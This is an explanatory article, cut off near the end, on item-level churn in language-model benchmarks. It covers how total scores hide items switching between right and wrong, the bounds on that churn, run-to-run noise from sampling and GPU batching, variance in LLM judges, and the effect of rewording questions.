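# Item-level churn beneath stable benchmark scores

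## What a total score leaves out

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed list of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. A model's total score, or accuracy, is the share of items it gets right. Developers publish total scores when they release a model. Customers compare them before they buy, and some AI companies treat certain scores as a warning that a model may be close to a dangerous capability.

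A total score comes from one test run and depends on more than the model. The run's configuration consists of the model version, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words), the software that serves the model, and the grader. Changing any part of the configuration may change the score, or it may leave the score the same while the model solves a different set of items.

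Suppose a model takes a ten-item benchmark twice. It misses items 9 and 10 in the first run and items 3 and 7 in the second. Four of the ten results changed, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Both runs still score 80%, so anyone who sees only the totals will conclude that nothing changed.

The same thing happens on real tests. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, put sixteen AI systems through 555 business tasks, such as handling a customer's refund, and repeated the whole exercise three times. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third. Thirty tasks had switched between the two. (Some of the switching may come from the simulated customer, which is itself a language model and does not phrase its requests identically each time.)

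### Gains, losses and churn

Two runs on the same N items sort those items into four groups:

| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First run right** | a (both right) | b (losses) |
| **First run wrong** | c (gains) | d (both wrong) |

The first run's score is pA = (a + b)/N and the second's is pB = (a + c)/N. Subtract one from the other and a cancels:

pB − pA = (c − b)/N

Churn is the share of items that switched in either direction:

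churn = (b + c)/N

The score difference subtracts losses from gains, while churn adds them. The difference is therefore zero whenever gains and losses are equal, however many there are. Gemini 3.8 Flash has equal totals, so its thirty switches must split evenly, with b = 15 and c = 15, which leaves a = 465 and d = 60. The score difference is zero and churn is 30/555, or 5.4%.

Comparisons with no difference in total score can have very different amounts of churn. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it, and in 145 of them the two had exactly the same accuracy. In 17 of those 145, no item switched. The median churn was 7.2%, and the maximum was 34.3%, on a test of 198 questions where the copy lost 34 items and gained 34 others. The short test partly explains this extreme case, since gains and losses are more likely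 to balance by chance when there are few items. Still, a reader who knew only that the score was unchanged could not distinguish this case from the 17 with no churn.

Papers often report losses separately as "negative flips", but they differ in what they divide them by. Some use all N items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses only the items that the old model got right, so its rate is b/(a + b). The two rates are close for the Gemini runs, at 2.7% and 3.1%. If the old model solves 20% of items and the new version fails a quarter of those, the rates are 5% and 25%.

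### Where the idea came from

Engineers who maintained ordinary classifiers ran into this problem first. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues described a team that repeatedly retrains a classifier as new data and features come in. They used "churn" to mean the share of cases on which two versions disagree, and sorted the disagreements into wins and losses. They argued that needless changes disorient users, disrupt software that depends on the classifier, and make it harder to establish that the new version is better.

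*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) traces the measurement, which is older than its name, to 2004, when Madani and colleagues used disagreement between classifiers to estimate how well the classifiers would do on new data. For the 2021 paper, the researchers trained one image classifier five times with the same data, features and recipe, so that only chance varied. Its accuracy was near 91.7% each time, but any two of the trained copies disagreed on about 8% of the images.

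*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) considered model updates from the user's side. When photo software is updated, every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward, even if the average has improved. The paper called these new mistakes negative flips, and the reverse positive flips. Two image networks that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but differed on 10.4% of the pictures. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) found that negative flips were widespread among language classifiers on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted flips in both directions after large language models were compressed.

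### How much churn two scores allow

Two total scores put some limits on churn. Churn is gains plus losses, and the score difference is gains minus losses, so churn is at least the absolute score difference.

For the upper limit, add the two scores. Items in a count twice, so pA + pB = (2a + b + c)/N, and therefore churn = pA + pB − 2a/N. Since a can't be negative, churn is at most pA + pB, and it gets there only if no item was right in both runs. The same step with the two error rates gives churn = 2 − pA − pB − 2d/N, so churn is also at most 2 − pA − pB, which it reaches when no item was wrong in both. Putting these together:

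|pA − pB| ≤ churn ≤ the smaller of pA + pB and 2 − pA − pB

If a model scores 80% in both runs, churn can be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The ten-item example above reaches the maximum because the model got no item wrong in both runs. At 95% in both runs, the maximum is only 10%, so churn must be low on a benchmark that models have nearly solved.

Cormier and colleagues considered an old classifier with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. Churn between them can be as low as 1%, if the new version gets right everything the old one did, or as high as 19%. At 1% churn, the new version is right in every disagreement, and labelling ten of them is enough to show that it is better. At 19%, it is right in only ten of every nineteen disagreements, so the team has to label almost a thousand.

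A useful reference point within the range is the churn expected if the two sets of solved items were independent. An item would then be a loss with probability pA(1 − pB) and a gain with probability (1 − pA)pB. If both runs score 80%, the expected churn is 16% + 16% = 32%. Yan and colleagues used this reference point to compare losses across datasets with different error rates. When they trained a smaller image network twice, the second copy lost 6.4% of the pictures, about 30% of the loss expected from independent networks.

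| Comparison | Score in both | Possible churn | Churn if unrelated | Actual churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-item example | 80% | 0–40% | 32% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, two rounds (Banerjee and colleagues) | 86.5% | 0–27.0% | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| Two image networks (Yan and colleagues) | 78.3% | 0–43.4% | 34.0% | 10.4% |

Real pairs of models disagree on far fewer items than they would if their sets of correct answers were unrelated, because some items are easy for nearly every model and others are hard for nearly every model. If each item is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, subtracting the first run's score from the second's gives 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. When the totals are equal, these differences average zero and their variance equals the churn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates this variance for more than a hundred thousand pairs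 of models and finds that on many benchmarks it is close to p(1 − p), where p is the total score. Unrelated sets would give 2p(1 − p). So two different models that both score 80% will typically disagree on about 16% of the items, half the unrelated figure. This pattern is empirical and has exceptions, and particular pairs can fall far from it.

### Changed marks and changed answers

Churn, measured as b + c, counts only changes in correctness. If an update replaces one wrong answer with another, the item stays in d. Sheng and Lu give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale", which the benchmark marks right, and its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey", so the item counts as a loss. Had Qwen2.5 answered "elephant", the answer would still have changed, but the item would not have counted toward churn.

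Cormier and colleagues didn't need to separate changed answers from changed marks, because their classifiers had only two classes and every changed answer changed the mark. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had more classes and counted every changed answer, so their 8% includes some changes from one wrong answer to another. They proved that changed answers, too, can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. The other ceiling, pA + pB, holds only for correctness, because two models that get every item wrong have no churn in correctness but may still disagree on every answer.

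Dutta and colleagues did not count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. On tasks where the model writes its answer freely, two outputs rarely match word for word, so nearly every wrong item would count as changed. They also thought users may care less about which wrong option a model picks on a multiple-choice test. Including these changes would have raised their flip counts by 19% on one multiple-choice test and by 43% on another, so churn figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers count the same kinds of changes.

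### Solve probability

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a right or wrong mark shows only how one attempt turned out. An item's solve probability is the chance that the model gets it right in one attempt under a given configuration. If that probability is 0.5, two attempts by the same unchanged model will have different results half of the time.

A single run doesn't show whether a model solved a problem reliably or by luck. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports three runs of OpenAI's models on 25 engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three runs, although the error bars on the two models' first-run scores overlapped.

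Solve probabilities also let us examine how individual items contribute to a higher score. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, points out that a rise of two percentage points fits at least three patterns. Suppose the score on a 1,000-item benchmark goes from 60% to 62%. Every item's solve probability may have risen by 0.02, or 25 items may have gone from 0.1 to 0.9 while the other 975 didn't change, or 100 items may have risen by 0.8 while 75 fell by 0.8. A customer who depends on particular items would welcome the first two patterns but might well refuse the third.

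Counting gains and losses in a single pair of runs does not show whether any items became harder for the model. Suppose every item had a solve probability of 0.60 in the old version and 0.62 in the new one. One run of each version would then show gains on about 24.8% of items and losses on about 22.8%. Churn would be nearly 48% even though no item became harder.

The remedy is to attempt each item many times under both versions. Cacioli did this for Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with ten attempts per item on 2,000 exam questions, and compared the results with a single run of each model with random word choice switched off. In the single runs, 329 items appeared to change, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten attempts. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed. The figure of 179 is probably too high, because Cacioli counted a shift of two right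 answers in ten as reliable, and an unchanged item that a model has a 0.5 probability of solving will shift that far about half of the time.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used fifty attempts per item and a stricter rule, counting a shift only if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on 500 graduate-level knowledge questions rose by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 8.2% of the questions and reliably worse on 5.0%, which is Cacioli's third pattern.

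## Running the same test twice

When a tester runs an unchanged configuration twice, the churn between the runs is the noise floor, which is also present in every other comparison. If two models or two prompts disagree on 15% of items, some of those disagreements would have appeared without any change.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a number yᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

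P(token i) = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and a high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of draws. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

On shared servers, running the same test twice often gives different results because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. Just above 1, the numbers bfloat16 can store are about 0.0078 apart. If the two small numbers are added first, the sum is 1.0043, which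 rounds up to 1.0078. If the 1 is added second, each small number is lost to rounding and the result is 1.

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the serving software chooses its kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU) to suit the batch. This choice affects the order of additions inside the model. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. The numbers behind an answer can therefore depend on which other requests arrived at the same moment.

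A tiny difference matters when two tokens are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. From there on the two answers had different text to build on. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, all at temperature 0, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. In 32-bit arithmetic the standard deviation was zero. (The contest has only 30 problems, which inflates the figure. On a test of 500 problems the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. A different GPU is also, strictly, a different configuration, but the batch on a shared server changes without anyone deciding to change it.)

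In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published kernels that always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, a property called batch invariance. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have both adopted this approach, but it is slow. In one test, a single request that needed deterministic output forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times. Speed may soon stop being the obstacle, but new kernels can make results depend on the batch again. In *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), Bao, Wang and Chen checked 83 released kernels and related programs and found that 19 were not batch-invariant.

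Deterministic serving makes reruns identical, which helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't reduce the model's underlying uncertainty. An item with a solve probability of 0.5 is still marked either right or wrong, and the rerun repeats that mark. Wang notes that fixing the seed or lowering the temperature works only if the model is exactly the same. After even the smallest update, near-ties resolve differently, and the variation that the identical reruns hid reappears.

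Temperature 0 can also make a model perform worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. One agent solved 31.4% of programming tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so testers often cannot choose it.

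Agents have more opportunities to diverge than models that answer a single question. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs at temperature 0 on one bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

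### Why the total barely moves

Take an item with solve probability p and two independent runs. The chance of right then wrong is p(1 − p), and the chance of wrong then right is the same, so the item switches with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over N items, this gives the noise floor:

expected churn = (1/N) Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Because the formula is an average, adding more items of the same kind to the benchmark increases the number that switch but not the share.

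The total behaves differently. Each item's mark has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the variances of independent marks add up. The total score is the sum of the marks divided by N, so, as Wang shows, its variance from run to run is

(1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = expected churn / 2N

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this, and it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. The model always solves 600 of them, never solves 200, and solves each of the remaining 200 half the time. Its mean score is 70%. Only the last 200 items can switch between two runs, each with probability 0.5, so about 100 switch and churn is 10%. The standard deviation of a single run's score is √(0.10/2,000), or 0.7 points. Each switch is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the switches mostly cancel, and the two scores typically differ by about ten items, or one point.

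| Items, in the same proportions | Standard deviation of the total | Items that switch | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 10,000 | 10% |

A longer benchmark therefore makes the total look steadier while the individual results stay exactly as unsteady as they were.

The noise floor depends on how the solve probabilities are spread. If every item is always solved or never solved, the noise floor is zero. For a given total score P, it is highest when every item has the same solve probability, reaching 2P(1 − P), or 42% at a score of 70%. Real benchmarks fall in between. Wang finds that a U-shaped distribution, with most items near 0 or near 1, fits the data well. This distribution implies a noise floor of P(1 − P), or 21% at a score of 70%. This rule of thumb applies to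 models that sample at ordinary temperatures, and the noise floor is usually lower at low temperatures.

The formula also works backwards, from a published standard deviation to the churn behind it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, with two agent frameworks and two temperatures. Between the best and worst of ten runs, scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Churn is then roughly 2 × 500 × 0.015², or 22%. So two runs that differ by a point or two would disagree on about 110 of the 500 tasks. (Ten runs pin down a standard deviation only loosely, and squaring it magnifies the error.)

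All this assumes that the items vary independently. A server fault or a broken answer parser can spoil a whole run and change the total far more than the formula predicts. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like such a case. Over ten runs, Mixtral gave the same answer at least nine times on 99% of questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. One bad run among the ten could produce that spread, but independent variation couldn't on a benchmark of more than about thirty questions.

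The same algebra shows how the noise floor enters a comparison between two different configurations. If an item has solve probability p under the first and q under the second, it switches with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which can be rearranged as

[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2 + (p − q)²

Expected churn between two configurations is thus the average of their two noise floors plus the mean squared change in solve probability. Only the second part reflects a real change in what the model can do, and it is often the smaller of the two. In the earlier example, where every item rose from 0.60 to 0.62, that part accounts for 0.04 percentage points of the churn.

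### Several attempts at each item

With K independent attempts at an item, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, and the chance of success every time is p^K. The averages of these over all items are the at-least-once score and the every-time score. Papers usually call them pass@k and pass^k. On the 1,000-item benchmark above, they move apart like this:

| Attempts | At-least-once score | Every-time score |
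|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 60.0% |

As the number of attempts per item grows, the share of items solved at least once rises toward the share that the model can ever solve, and the share solved on every attempt falls toward the share that it always solves. Items that the model rarely solves keep the at-least-once share rising for much longer. If the model solves an item one time in twenty, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, which matters for tests of dangerous capabilities.

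Let p be the probability that a model solves an item on a single attempt. With two attempts, the gap between the score for solving the item at least once and the score for solving it every time is 1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p(1 − p), which is the expected churn between two runs. With three attempts, the gap is 3p(1 − p), so churn is two thirds of the gap. Many papers report these two scores without mentioning churn, but readers can calculate it from them.

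Using the total score in the formulas in place of the separate solve probabilities gives wrong results. In the example, it would give an at-least-once score of 99.8% after five attempts, when the true figure is 79.4%. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. The shortcut predicts that over five attempts it would solve 88% of tasks at least once and 0.5% every time. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

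Solve probabilities are never known exactly, so testers estimate the scores from m recorded runs. If an item was solved in c of them, the chance that K runs picked from the m include at least one success is 1 − C(m − c, K)/C(m, K), where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K runs from m. The chance that all K are successes is C(c, K)/C(m, K). For an item solved once in ten runs, with K = 5, the chances are 50% and 0%.

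### What reruns have found

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice tasks through commercial servers. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and measured agreement in two ways. TARr@10 is the share of questions on which all ten outputs matched character for character, and TARa@10 is the share on which all ten gave the same final answer.

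GPT-4o gave the same final answer all ten times on 99.6% of puzzles about the order of three objects, though the full text matched on only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer all ten times on only half of the questions, and the full text matched on none. Its median accuracy there was 69%, but it answered 88% of the questions correctly at least once and 44% correctly every time. Overall accuracy varied by as much as 15 points between runs on some tasks. Agreement was lower when outputs were longer. Llama 3 8B gave deterministic results when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, which is consistent with batching causing the variation.

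The most quoted result, a 72-point gap for Mixtral on college mathematics, is the difference between the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in ten runs (75%) and the share it answered correctly every time (3%). No two runs had scores 72 points apart. On questions with four options, blind guessing would be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time, so the 75% is weak evidence of what the model knew.

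Pinhanez and colleagues studied smaller open models on multiple-choice questions, also with ten repetitions. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53% of the questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. The standard deviation of its accuracy rose only from 0.4 points to 0.5 and then 0.6, so judging consistency by the spread of total scores would have missed nearly all of the drop. Models with around 70 billion parameters were consistent on 87% to 98% of questions, though Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to have been trained on the questions.

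In recent tests, agents varied widely in how consistently they solved the same tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop-computer tasks at low reasoning effort. The model solved 42 every time, missed six every time, and solved the other two in four runs out of five. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave the same model three attempts at 29 software tasks involving games. The model solved 11 in the first attempt and 18 in at least one, but only 10 in all three. *CausalDS* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on questions about cause and effect. *ComponentBench* (2026) had models operate the buttons, sliders and menus of web pages from screenshots. GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both runs, although 24 tasks changed from failure to success and 24 from success to failure. The last column below follows from the pattern of successes in each case.

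| Model and test | Items | Runs | At least once | Every time | Churn between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks (*cua-speedrun*) | 50 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cause and effect (*CausalDS*) | 97 | 3 | 94.8% | 86.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, web controls (*ComponentBench*) | 278 | 2 | 61.2% | 43.9% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5, cause and effect (*CausalDS*) | 97 | 3 | 90.7% | 63.9% | 17.9% |
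| GPT-6 Astra, game software (*CUA-SWE*) | 29 | 3 | 62.1% | 34.5% | 18.4% |

GPT-6 Astra appears at both ends of the table, so the noise floor has to be measured for each combination of model and benchmark. The figures from the short tests are rough, but sampling error alone can hardly explain a range from 1.6% to 18.4%.

Whether newer models are steadier depends partly on the measure. In *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 have similar at-least-once scores, but Astra's every-time score is 23 points higher. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which ran 15 models from 2024 to mid-2026 five times per task, found only small improvements in overall reliability over those two years. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, and the study suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to attempt a task. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, and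 it adjusts its measures to separate reliability from capability, whereas raw churn has to fall as scores approach 100%. For a customer who wants to know how often a result will change, raw churn is the relevant measure, whatever the reason for its decline.

Churn in the strict sense does not apply to tasks that give partial credit, but the pattern is the same. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times. Total scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points and the ranking changed little, while an agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted one task, ranking 19 versions of an underwater adhesive, five times and scored from 0.238 to 0.975. Agent rankings are not always as stable as in *Accelerate Bench*. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*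 (2026) compared agent configurations on four tasks and attributed 53.9% of the variance in scores to repeating the same configuration, more than to all the differences between configurations.

### When the grader varies

The discussion so far has assumed a consistent grader. A multiple-choice key or a set of software tests will normally mark the same answer the same way every time. But many benchmarks use a second language model as a judge, and its verdict on the same answer can vary between runs. If a judge marks a particular answer as correct nine times in ten, the item's grade will differ between two runs 18% of the time, even when the answer is identical.

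Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, isolated this effect on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both sets of answers fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and the average of the two judgments determined a win, tie or loss. Three unchanged runs gave total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other.

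Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Close calls were also more likely to change. When the judge had rated the answers as equal, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when its preference was strong. Yorke deliberately chose two evenly matched models, so 21.2% is probably higher than typical. In another study that Yorke cites, Ayyagari reran four judges ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed.

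The judge's instructions also affect the noise floor. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the noise floor fell to between 2.0% and 7.0%, partly because the judge declared far more ties. The study had no correct verdicts to compare against, so we can't tell whether the steadier judge was also more accurate.

For long agent tasks, the judge may be a minor source of churn. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of the coding model GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. Across 32 test scenarios, the agent passed a formal check every time in 15, never in one, and sometimes in 16. That check accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index, so most of the instability came from whether the agent finished the job, and relatively little from the judge's rating of its work.

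Yorke also replaced the judge. In runs from May 2026, switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted the total by 0.18 points and changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. GPT-4.1's own verdicts differed on 19.3% of prompts between May and August, which leaves 19.0 points that rerunning the old judge does not explain. This remainder is provisional because a proper comparison subtracts the average of both judges' noise floors, and Yorke ran Gemini only once. The remainder would be larger if Gemini is more consistent than GPT-4.1 and smaller if it is less consistent.

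## Rewording the question

Each benchmark question has one wording, but people phrase the same request in many ways. If more results switch between correct and incorrect when the wording changes than when the same wording is rerun, the model's solve probability depends on the phrasing. To measure this, a tester needs several wordings of each question, and most of the difficulty is in making sure that they mean the same thing and have the same correct answer.

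### Building a paraphrase test

Rewriting thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so researchers have a language model do it and then filter the results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, and each request included a hint about structure (reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive voice) or tone (formal, casual, inquisitive). A program dropped rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged, yes or no, whether the two questions asked for the same thing. Finally, a small model trained to recognise entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from another, checked each pair in both directions. If the original entails the rewording but not the reverse, the rewording has lost information.

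Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs. Their verdicts matched the filters' results on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

Other groups check rewordings differently. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) required the numbers in a reworded mathematics problem to match the original exactly, and requested new versions until they did. This check catches a lost number but not a lost condition. *Say It Another Way* (2025) kept the original sentence when no candidate passed the filters, which makes models look steadier than they are. The number of paraphrases accepted also depends on how strict the reviewers are. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), people reviewed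 50 model-written paraphrases of explanations rather than questions, and accepted 36 under a strict standard and 43 under a lenient one.

An invalid rewording usually shows up as a loss. If the rewriting model drops a number from a word problem, nobody can solve the new version, and every model that solved the original appears to have stumbled over the phrasing. (A faulty rewording can also produce a gain, if it makes the problem easier.) The every-time score suffers most, because one broken version is enough to fail the item. Suppose a share e of rewordings is broken, independently of one another. A problem with K rewordings then has at least one broken version with probability

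1 − (1 − e)^K

On GSM8K, people and filters disagreed about 7.6% of pairs. Each problem has about eight rewordings, so if all the disputed pairs were broken, nearly half of the problems would include a version that even a perfect model would fail.

Faghih and colleagues tested this by adding GPT-5 as a second judge, which raised agreement with people on GSM8K to about 97.7%. With this stricter filter, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1 mini's result on the original wording differed from its most common result fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. For GPT-3.5, the weaker model, the figure stayed near 12.7%. Bad rewordings therefore probably caused much of GPT-4.1 mini's small instability, but they don't explain GPT-3.5's.

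The group's follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used stricter checks throughout. In the first paper, six Qwen3 models scored an average of 5.4 points lower across all wordings of GSM8K than on the original wording. In the follow-up, the same models dropped 2.1 points. The two papers kept different sets of problems, so this comparison is rough, but faulty rewordings may have caused more than half of the 5.4-point drop.

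### How often results change

The first study tested 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen3, on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, with random word choice switched off. Averaging over all wordings moved most scores by 0 to 5 points, and none by more than 7.3.

Results on individual questions were much less steady. The result on the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings on up to 23.3% of questions, and at least two wordings led to different results on up to 47.6%. Both maxima come from the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figures were 3% and 15%.

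Some of these changes are neither gains nor losses. On the two factual benchmarks, a response could be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47.2% of SimpleQA questions but answered only 2.4% of them correctly under at least one wording, so nearly all of its conflicts were between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

On TruthfulQA, the same model's most common result differed from its original result on 23.1% of questions, while its score stayed at 16.9%. The paper's rates of change in each direction imply that 5.7% of questions went from right to wrong and 5.7% from wrong to right, so churn was 11.4%, about half of the 23.1%.

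The first paper reports conflicting every-time scores on GSM8K, with GPT-4.1 at 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in the other. The follow-up is a better guide. It scored every answer as right or wrong, tested 18 to 21 models per benchmark, and added MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BFCL (which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly). The scores below are medians across models.

| Benchmark | Typical number of wordings | Every time | Original wording | At least once |
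|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 9 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 7 | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | 10 | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| GSM8K | 7 | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |

Averaging over wordings gives a fairer score but still hides differences between models. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have averages within 0.1 points of each other. If a model must succeed on all of five wordings, Llama 3 leads by 10.0 points. If one success in five is enough, it trails by 9.3. With two wordings the trade-off is exact. For an item that the model solves under a share a of wordings, the two chances add up to

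[1 − (1 − a)²] + a² = 2a

so when two models have the same average, a lead on one score is an equal deficit on the other. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, 53% changed places depending on whether one success in five was enough.

### Rewording compared with rerunning

Some of this churn would have appeared without any rewording. To separate the effect of rewording from this variation, Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings each, and sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it gets only about 1% of questions right, so correctness has little room to vary.

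On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B had a noise floor of 6.6% and churn of 17.2% between wordings. The difference, 10.6 points, is the mean squared change in solve probability, and its square root is about 0.33. A harmless rewording therefore typically changes this model's solve probability on a question by about 33 percentage points, although the change is probably larger on some questions and close to zero on others.

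At temperature 0, unchanged reruns switched 0.2% to 4.9% of results, while different wordings switched up to 16.4%.

Rewording the question affects tests that allow several attempts. Using five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the score for answering correctly at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the score for answering correctly every time by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A tester who repeats a single prompt will therefore underestimate what the model can do and overestimate its reliability.

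Asking half of the questions in two wordings each takes no more calls than an ordinary run that asks every question once. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the average, at-least-once and every-time scores from this half were nearly always within five points of those from asking every question in both wordings.

### The 74.7-point gap

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect. It tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. Mistral Large wrote the rewordings, GPT-OSS-120B discarded those it classified as having a different answer, and Llama 3.3 70B marked the tested models' answers. About 20 rewordings per problem remained. Many went well beyond ordinary paraphrase by setting the problem on a farm or in an artist's studio, turning it into something like program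 code, or splitting it into a string of smaller questions.

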